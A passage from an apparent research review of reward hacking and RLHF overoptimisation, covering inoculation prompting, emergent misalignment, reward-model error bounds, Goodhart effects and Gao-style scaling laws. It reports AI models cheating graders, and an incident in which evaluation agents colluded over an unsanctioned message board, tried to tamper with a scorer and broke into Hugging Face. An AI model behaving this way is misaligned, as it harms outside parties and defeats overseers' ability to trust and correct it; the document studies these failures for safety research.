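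A rival explanation is that the model learns a set of tricks, with at most a mild habit of looking for them. This fits the models that cheated in new coding environments but behaved normally elsewhere. In a stronger version, the model learns to pursue whatever the grader rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a shortcut for one task could grow into such a habit and carry over to other tasks. Such a model could be dangerous without malice, because harming somebody might be the easiest way to get a high score. Unlike a malicious model, it would have no reason to misbehave when it saw no score to gain.

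Part of the misalignment in document-based experiments may come from training on documents about hacking. Golechha and colleagues found that the synthetic documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned. Such documents can't explain the rise in misalignment in Jose and Stastny's main experiment, which didn't use them, though its prompts did include hints about the hacks.

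### Permission as a remedy

Inoculation prompting leaves the flaws in the reward unchanged. If it works reliably, developers could prevent the spread of misbehaviour without fixing every flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used the technique in production training.

The method also works when models learn by imitation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then left the request out after training. The models showed less reward hacking, flattery and toxic language than models given ordinary fine-tuning. Prompts that were good at producing the behaviour before fine-tuning tended to work best.

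But the model may have learned the behaviour and tied it to certain cues. In a separate paper of the same name, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under a prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. The models behaved well with no system prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and even "You write secure code" brought out some of it. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern on three datasets. Harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, or even had the opposite meaning, could trigger misbehaviour. Training models on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

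This also complicates the evidence about character. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) attributes part of the benefit to the mere presence of a fixed prompt in training. The model can associate the new behaviour with any constant text, so the behaviour weakens when that text is removed. The permission may therefore account for less of the benefit than it seems to.

Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still hacked in 23% to 45% of cases across the evaluation settings after training on programming problems with prompts that encouraged hacking. These rates measure hacking itself, which Anthropic's version was never meant to stop. Golechha and colleagues tested six prompt variants on Olmo 7B, and in two tests they saw the most misbehaviour under prompts meant to inoculate the model.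 In a discussion of the results, one of them agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

Developers also have to know what they are permitting. A general statement that hacking is fine may cover a model that defeats its tests. It is less clear what developers should write in the prompt when the reward model has a flaw that nobody has found.

### The Hugging Face incident

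In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026), the motive that appeared most often in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked "in order to trick or tamper with it". The scorer was a program that checked for a secret string, not a learned reward model. Most of the agents already had the right string, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They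 wrongly believed that the program also checked how they had obtained it, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

The incident shows that a model trying to satisfy a grader can seriously harm people outside the task, which is more than a loss of usefulness. It can't show that errors in a learned reward model lead to such behaviour. The link to training is also uncertain. OpenAI reports that attempts to probe its infrastructure became more common and were reinforced during an earlier training run for the main model, and that this "may have contributed" to the incident. It also blames the agents' persistence on tasks they couldn't solve, their unauthorised communication, and their habit of adopting each other's goals. No comparison run shows how the model would have behaved without the reinforced cheating, and METR's investigators didn't check OpenAI's account. According to Greenblatt,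 the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. That looks more like score-seeking than general malice.

### Errors the model cannot recognise

In all these cases, a model could recognise the behaviour as cheating. The prompts or documents often described the hacks as hacks, and a program that quits before its tests run is plainly not a solution. Many errors in learned reward models give the policy no such clue. If a reward model slightly overrates length, for example, the padding it rewards may be indistinguishable from an honest attempt to be thorough.

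If learning to cheat leads a model to other bad behavior because it associates cheating with bad character, learning a slight preference for long answers should do so much less, since people don't usually think of long-winded writers as bad people. Telling the model that padding is allowed would then change little. On this account, the claim that reward hacking only wastes training may be roughly right when the reward slightly favors a style, but wrong when the model knowingly cheats.

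Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come closest to studying errors the model can't see. They put language models in small grid worlds where the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. The prompt gives the grid and the available actions but doesn't explain the goal or the reward. Training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward widened the gap between it and the hidden measure. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early and stopped exploring before they reached the safe one.

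So a flawed reward can make a model worse at the task even if the model isn't aware of cheating. Çağatan and Zhao measured the damage only inside the grid worlds, so their results don't show whether the models became dishonest or malicious elsewhere. No experiment in this section trained a policy on a learned reward model with a subtle error and then tested it for wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny's review of earlier work cites a case where fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences was enough to cause emergent misalignment. This is one reason not to assume that a hacked reward only makes a model less useful. If aesthetic preferences can have this effect, misalignment can spread even when the model doesn't represent its behaviour as fraud, and guesses about which traits are linked in a model are unreliable.

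Which of the two kinds an error belongs to also depends on the model. A weak model may write the South African reply, with its four fabricated paragraphs, without internally representing any of it as false, and an undeserved reward then teaches it a bad style. A stronger model may have the correct facts available and write the fabrications anyway. Rewarding that is much closer to rewarding deception, even though the reward model has made the same mistake.

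## How accurate must a reward model be, and on which outputs?

Every reward model makes errors, so a developer needs to know how large they can be and where they do harm. Let r(x, y) be the score for response y to prompt x, as before, and r\*(x, y) the true reward. The error is e(x, y) = r(x, y) − r\*(x, y), which is positive when the reward model overrates a response. "Robust enough" could then mean any of four things:

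1. Low average error on the training data. If μ is the distribution of responses that raters compared, then $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e(x,y)^2] \le \varepsilon^2$ for some small ε.
2. Local robustness. The average size of the error, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[|e(x,y)|]$, is at most ε for the current policy and for every policy within a small divergence of it.
3. Bounded error within a given divergence of the reference policy. The same average is at most ε for every policy π with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \kappa$, where κ is large enough to cover the whole training run.
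4. Worst-case robustness. For every prompt and every response, $e(x,y) \le \varepsilon$.

The second condition changes as the policy changes, so developers can meet it again during training by collecting new labels. A reward model that stays fixed for the whole run must meet the third condition before training starts.

| Grade | What it guarantees | Can developers test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low average training error | Good scores, on average, for responses like those the raters compared | Yes, with comparisons held back from training |
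| Local robustness | Gains in score over the next stretch of training are real, give or take 2ε | Largely, with new labels on the current policy's responses |
| Bounded error within a divergence | No policy inside the limit has an average score more than ε above its true reward | Only indirectly, because nobody can sample from every such policy |
| Worst-case robustness | No policy or attacker gets a score more than ε above what the response deserves | No, because a search can find a violation but can't rule one out |

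A limit on every error is much stronger than a limit on the average error. Applied to reward models, a calculation in *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from existing policies, shows that if every error lies between −ε and ε, the optimal policy for the reward model is at most ε²/(2β²) nats from the optimal policy for the true reward, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With ε = 0.1 and β = 1, this bound is 0.005 nats. With β = 0.1 it rises to 0.5 nats, so if the penalty is weaker, the reward model must be more accurate to keep the same bound. A small average error doesn't guarantee such a bound, because a few rare responses can still have very large errors.

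### One flawed reply in 10,000

Suppose the reference policy answers the question about the South African president with the right name and four fabricated paragraphs once in 10,000 tries. The reward model gives all the other replies the same score and this one b points more, though it should score no higher than the others. If the error is exactly b, the average error under the reference policy is b/10,000, or 0.0006 when b is 6. A test on 1,000 sampled replies would miss the flaw about 90% of the time. Somebody would have to read about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

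Best-of-n sampling picks the fabricated reply whenever it is among the n candidates, however small the bonus. The chance that it is among them is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, for n = 1,000 and about 63% for n = 10,000.

Under the optimal-policy formula, the size of the bonus matters. If p is the flawed reply's old probability, its new share is

$$\frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

At β = 1, a bonus of 6 multiplies the odds by about 400 and raises the share to about 4%. A bonus of 12 multiplies the odds by about 160,000 and raises the share to 94%.

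A policy that always gives the fabricated reply is only ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats from the reference policy, which gives it one time in 10,000. That is less than the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n. A policy that gives it one time in ten is 0.6 nats away, slightly less than the divergence of best-of-4. A tight limit on divergence therefore prevents the policy from always giving the fabricated reply, but still allows the reply to become a thousand times more common.

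### The coverage bound

The example suggests a general rule. To find the average error under a new policy, take each response's error under the old one and multiply it by the change in that response's probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[|e|] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)| \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[|e|]$$

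The error under the new policy is at most the error under the old one multiplied by the largest ratio of a response's new probability to its old probability. For the policy that always fabricates, the ratio is 10,000 and the old error is b/10,000, so the bound is b, which equals the actual error. For best-of-n, the ratio never exceeds n, because a response can be selected only if it is one of the n draws. With b = 12 and n = 1,000, the bound is 1.2 and the actual error is 1.14.

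If the raters compared responses from some other model, the ratio must use that model's distribution as its denominator. The ratio is infinite for any response that the new policy can produce but the training data could never have contained, which makes the bound vacuous.

The largest ratio can be too pessimistic. Suppose training raises one response's probability from one in ten billion to one in a million and barely changes the rest. The largest ratio is 10,000, although the policy is almost the same. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead use the average ratio under the new policy, which is about 1.01 here. The average error under the new policy is then at most the square root of the product of this average ratio and the mean squared error under the old policy. For the policy that always fabricates, this bound is also b.

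The same arithmetic supports Greenblatt's argument for repeated feedback. If no response has more than doubled in probability since the last batch of labels, the average error has at most doubled. New labels on the current policy's outputs reset the ratio to 1, provided the retrained reward model is accurate on those outputs.

One kind of local error can be found without labels, which are expensive. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, and show that the more often the policy produces such mismatched pairs, the larger the reward model's loss on that policy's outputs must be. The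 full argument, which links such pairs to sharp peaks in the training objective, covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions, but language models choose from discrete words, with no obvious measure of distance between them. The check also misses errors that are consistent across similar responses. For example, if the reward model overrates the four fabricated paragraphs by a similar amount in every wording, the score does not jump between wordings.

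### Why overrating does more damage

Now suppose the reward model underrates the rare reply by 12 points. At β = 1, the reply's share falls from one in 10,000 to less than one in a billion. Even if the reply was excellent, users lose little because they almost never saw it before.

The asymmetry holds more generally. Let π̂ be the policy that training produces and π\* any good policy we would like to match. If π̂ scores at least as well as π\* on the reward model, then

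$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]$$

Each true reward is the score minus the error. Overrating does harm on the responses of π̂, which training pushes towards high scores, including undeserved ones. Underrating matters only on the responses of π\*, and there are usually many good ways to answer a question, so one good policy with fair scores is enough. This is why the definition of worst-case robustness above limits errors in one direction only.

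Underrating good answers can be harmful. If a reward model marks down every answer that admits uncertainty, training will remove all honest answers to uncertain questions.

Some errors can speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. A response that scores below the policy's current average generally doesn't gain probability, so it usually doesn't matter whether its low score is correct. In one of their simulations, the best response earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. If the mediocre response starts more likely than the best one, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and then stalls there. If the reward model wrongly scores that response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

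They saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model than the other, giving half credit for following just one could lead it to learn only the easy one.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimising a proxy reward could never lower the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

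A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give a higher average score to a policy with a lower average true reward. Suppose a good, a passable and a bad reply have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that gives the good reply 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both true reward and score. A policy that always gives the passable reply has a true reward of 1 but a score of 1.5.

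Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all the small adjustments to it. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the useless case in which one of the two rates every policy the same. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted average, and so linear in how often the policy takes each action. Policies with equal true reward therefore form a flat slice through the space of policies, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two kinds of slice aren't parallel, they cross, and a small change in policy near the crossing can raise one reward while lowering the other. If they are parallel, the two rewards rank policies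 in either identical or exactly opposite orders, and the proxy is unhackable only when the orders are identical.

Looking only at policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also has volume. With a finite list of policies, there is always some imperfect proxy that can't be hacked. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which rooms to clean in a house with three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom can't be hacked. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values two clean rooms more than one.

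Language models assign probabilities to responses, so the theorem's main case fits them better than the finite list does. But the theorem only establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training would move from one to the other or how much would be lost if it did. In the example with three replies, the loss is only 0.2. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and can't be safely optimised, so developers should check the resulting policy before using it. That advice seems sound, but the theorem alone doesn't show that optimisation is unsafe in the ordinary sense.

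*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) provides a more useful threshold. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

### Omitted features

A reward model can also go wrong by leaving out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that a person values. For a recommender system, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot keeps increasing the value of a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

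One theorem shows that optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Its two main conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall very low.

The proof starts with the possible states that are at least acceptable to the person. The first condition guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can take a little more from an unmentioned attribute and give it to a mentioned one. This raises the proxy score above that of every acceptable state, so a robot that keeps optimising must leave the acceptable states. In the recommender example, the person's total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

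They also prove a more hopeful result. If the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, and the robot never wastes resources, then any gain on the proxy within some region around the current state is a real gain. People can accumulate such gains by updating the proxy before the robot leaves that region. This again supports local robustness, but it depends on people knowing which attributes matter most and on the robot moving slowly enough for them to react.

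Neither result transfers directly to chatbots. A learned reward model rarely omits a quality altogether and is more likely to give it the wrong weight. The theorem also requires that outputs can get worse without limit, but a short reply can't.

### Low training error with high regret

The most direct results on training error are in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024), which measures regret, the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best possible one. If the data give every action in every state some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

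To prove the second result, they pick a bad policy whose behaviour hardly appears in the data and have the reward model give the highest score to everything that policy does. The model's average error barely changes, but the bad policy becomes optimal under it. They show that similar failures remain possible when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

The two results are compatible because how low the error must be depends on how rare the worst behaviour is in the data. In the fabrication example, an average error below 0.0012 rules out a bonus of 12 for a reply that occurs once in 10,000 tries. Ruling out the same bonus for a reply that occurs once in a million tries would require an average error a hundred times smaller. Language models can write so many different bad replies that some will always be too rare for any test to detect.

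The theorem leaves open whether training produces such a reward model. The proof puts the error in the worst possible place, but a neural network scores an unseen reply by generalising from similar ones, so it might score that reply correctly.

Huang and colleagues prove a similar limit for methods that pick among sampled responses. They fix the mean squared error ε² under the reference policy, and let C be the average probability ratio for the good policy one hopes to match. For every such method, there is a case where it falls short of the good policy by at least ¼√(Cε²). More computing power doesn't remove this shortfall, because the scores don't distinguish the good rare responses from the bad ones.

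For best-of-n, they show that the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and the range of the reward. The first term falls as more draws make it likelier that a good response is among them. The second rises as the draws reach rarer responses with unreliable scores. In the worst case, the shortfall really does grow with n in this way, so more sampling eventually hurts.

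A developer who evaluates outputs with the same reward model may not notice this growing shortfall. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts the shortfall with best-of-n's win rate against the reference policy when the reward model is the judge, which is n/(n + 1). At n = 1,000, that win rate is 99.9%, whatever the true quality of the outputs.

Other recent work is more encouraging. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the trained policy's shortfall shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data halves it. This result requires the training data to cover the relevant features of responses, and the paper warns that ignoring misspecified rewards in safety-critical uses could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) divides the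 error by source into limited sampling, how developers compute the KL penalty, and the reward model, including the policy's drift away from the reward model's training data. More prompts and samples reduce the sampling error but not the error from the reward model. Liu and colleagues still count the question of when optimising a proxy remains safe among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

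In tasks with many steps, even a small error on every step can be too much. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its goal, then must spend a long time in a state that gives little reward. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each moment spent at a useful stopping point on the way. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays at the stopping point forever, because it can collect the M/20 again and again.

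### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent such failures. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it can depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15 nats. Rarer, more extreme scores require even less divergence. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is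 e⁻ᵗ, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

When scores are heavy-tailed, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference policy. The divergence penalty stays small because these policies behave like the reference policy almost all the time. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the score and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the reference policy.

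The opposite result holds when errors and true reward are light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy's true reward then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The optimal-policy formula suggests why, since it multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), which equals exp(r\*/β) times exp(e/β). If r\* and e are independent, selecting for large errors does not weaken the selection for true reward.

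To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed on most samples, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model scored highly. The best text they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 points. They couldn't rule out worse text among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

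Light tails alone don't make optimisation safe, because errors probably aren't independent of true quality in practice. In a counterexample from the same paper, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses, but its errors on middling ones have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. A response with a score of 10 is almost certain to be a middling one with a large positive error, because an error five standard deviations out is far more common than a quality ten standard deviations out. As selection pushes scores higher, average quality levels off at one standard deviation above the mean, the top of the middling range. Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence between errors and true reward explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline even though reward models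 seem to be light-tailed.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely both grow, which would allow real improvement. Capping the score also removes the heavy tail, but it wouldn't fix the fabrication example, where a bonus of 12 is enough for the flaw to take over at β = 1.

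### Errors that training may not reach

Most of these theorems concern the behavior of the best-scoring policy or the existence of some bad policy. Real training runs start from a particular policy and stop after a limited time, and Shang and colleagues show that this can protect against rare errors. In their simplified model, each response's effect on an update is proportional to its current probability, so if the reward model is wrong only about very rare responses, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. Training would eventually reach the 94% share in the fabrication example, but a short run may stop far short of it.

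The theorem's protection weakens quickly as training continues. Suppose a run is just short enough for the theorem to cover a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 responses. The theorem would cover a run twice as long only if the flaw were a thousand times rarer, given a tolerance of 10 percentage points between the two policies and rewards between −1 and 1. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a longer run may still be harmless.

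Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. A run that draws a million responses from the reference policy would include about a hundred of the fabricated ones. If one lands in a GRPO group with 15 others that all received the same reward, its advantage is 3.9 whatever the size of its bonus, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A response can also become more likely without ever being sampled, if it shares features with responses that training rewards. For example, a policy rewarded for confident detail in accurate answers may start to fabricate details.

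Shang and colleagues tested whether the theory helps predict the results of real training. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model in place of the true reward. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes about responses that score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help, so errors on rare responses were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted the gain so poorly.

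## What happens to true quality as optimisation against a reward model goes on?

In most experiments, true quality rises at first, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Theorems about optimal policies don't determine the point at which true quality starts to fall in a real run, so researchers have to measure it. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the foundational measurement in 2022, and researchers still compare their own curves with it.

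### A gold reward model in place of raters

Neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly in quality, so measuring each one with human raters would have required a great many labels. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

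They then optimised GPT-3 policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, using PPO or best-of-n. They scored the results with the gold model, which was not used in the optimisation. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of candidates grew:

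| Candidates | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score fluctuates on a single prompt, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. The last row also shows the limits of the gold standard, which scores a pothole above a sponge when few people would.

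So the experiment does not measure any mismatch between the gold scores and what people want. If the gold model scored the four fabricated paragraphs in the South African reply highly, the experiment would count more fabrication of that kind as an improvement. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so the results might not transfer to human judgement. The proxies and the gold model were all GPT-3 models, and if they made the same errors, true quality could decline more steeply than the gold scores.

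### The two laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and let R be the gain in gold score. For best-of-n sampling, the averages fit

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning they fit

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, α reflects how fast quality improves and β how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own values of α and β. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several on their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The second formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

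To find the peak, set the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. At 60,000 candidates the gain is still 1.16. It would fall to zero at d = 5, but reaching that distance would take about 200 billion candidates. Best-of-n overoptimises slowly because its divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

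For reinforcement learning, take α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented. The gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 (20 nats) and falls back to zero at d = 12.2 (148 nats). Under this law, the gain returns to zero at e times the peak's d, whatever the coefficients. A policy can move that far because each training step starts from where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

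The two methods look more alike if one plots the gold score against the proxy score rather than against divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher.

The best-of-n law also predicted data that Gao and colleagues had not seen when they chose its form. They chose it using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it predicted the new scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they had already seen the later data when they chose the form, so they could only check that a curve fitted to the early part of a run extended to the later part. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is a problem for developers, who can track the proxy score at no extra cost but not the true score.

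### What shifts the peak

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. A modest fall in β matters a lot because the position of the peak depends on it exponentially. In the made-up example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 2.2.

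More data helped too, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training for longer on the same comparisons made little difference. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the loss on test data was 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to improve clearly on chance, although the researchers say this contradicts other internal findings and may be an artefact of their setup.

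Policy size mattered less than expected. A bigger policy might find a reward model's flaws sooner, but the 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, having started from better answers. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and both policies are very small by current standards.

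The result on the KL penalty challenges standard practice the most. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but no higher gold score. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, so it affected true quality in a similar way to stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be especially sensitive to training settings. They also couldn't explain why PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did. They used their law to derive a formula for the benefit of repeated rounds of feedback, but did not test the assumptions behind it.

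### Four Goodhart effects

To explain the bend in the curve, Gao and colleagues turned to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal:

- In the regressional effect, selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky errors. The usual illustration, which appears in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest ones are seldom the best.
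- In the extremal effect, optimisation leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. If longer answers were always better among the answers that raters compared, a reward model may score length without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping.
- In the causal effect, somebody changes the measure by a route that doesn't pass through the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises them without teaching anybody anything.
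- In the adversarial effect, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and that both follow normal distributions. Then the expected quality of a response with score c is

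$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose true quality and error both average zero and have equal variances. The fraction is then one half. On average, error makes up half of any high score, so a response that scores 2 has an expected true quality of 1.

This makes the proxy overestimate quality, but a higher score still always means higher expected quality, because the fraction is always positive. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the quality, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 0.2 and one that scores 4 has 0.4. Optimisation is then inefficient, but it continues to raise expected quality.

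Since their gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors break the formula's assumptions or another effect is involved. Heavy-tailed errors would break them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. But Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails, which makes this explanation of Gao's curves less likely.

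Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal effect. They interpret β as the strength of this effect, so the fall in β for larger reward models would mean that those models are more robust. The regressional effect would then appear as the difference between how steeply the proxy score rises with d and the gold law's coefficient α. They expected the causal effect to look much like the regressional one in their data. This interpretation is plausible, but none of their experiments separates the effects. They did not expect to see the adversarial effect, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating the laws to models that can do so.

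### Preference tuning without a reward model

If querying a reward model on unfamiliar answers causes overoptimisation, a method with no separate reward model might avoid it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three fit the policy to the same comparisons but use different loss functions. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summaries were better than the human-written ones.

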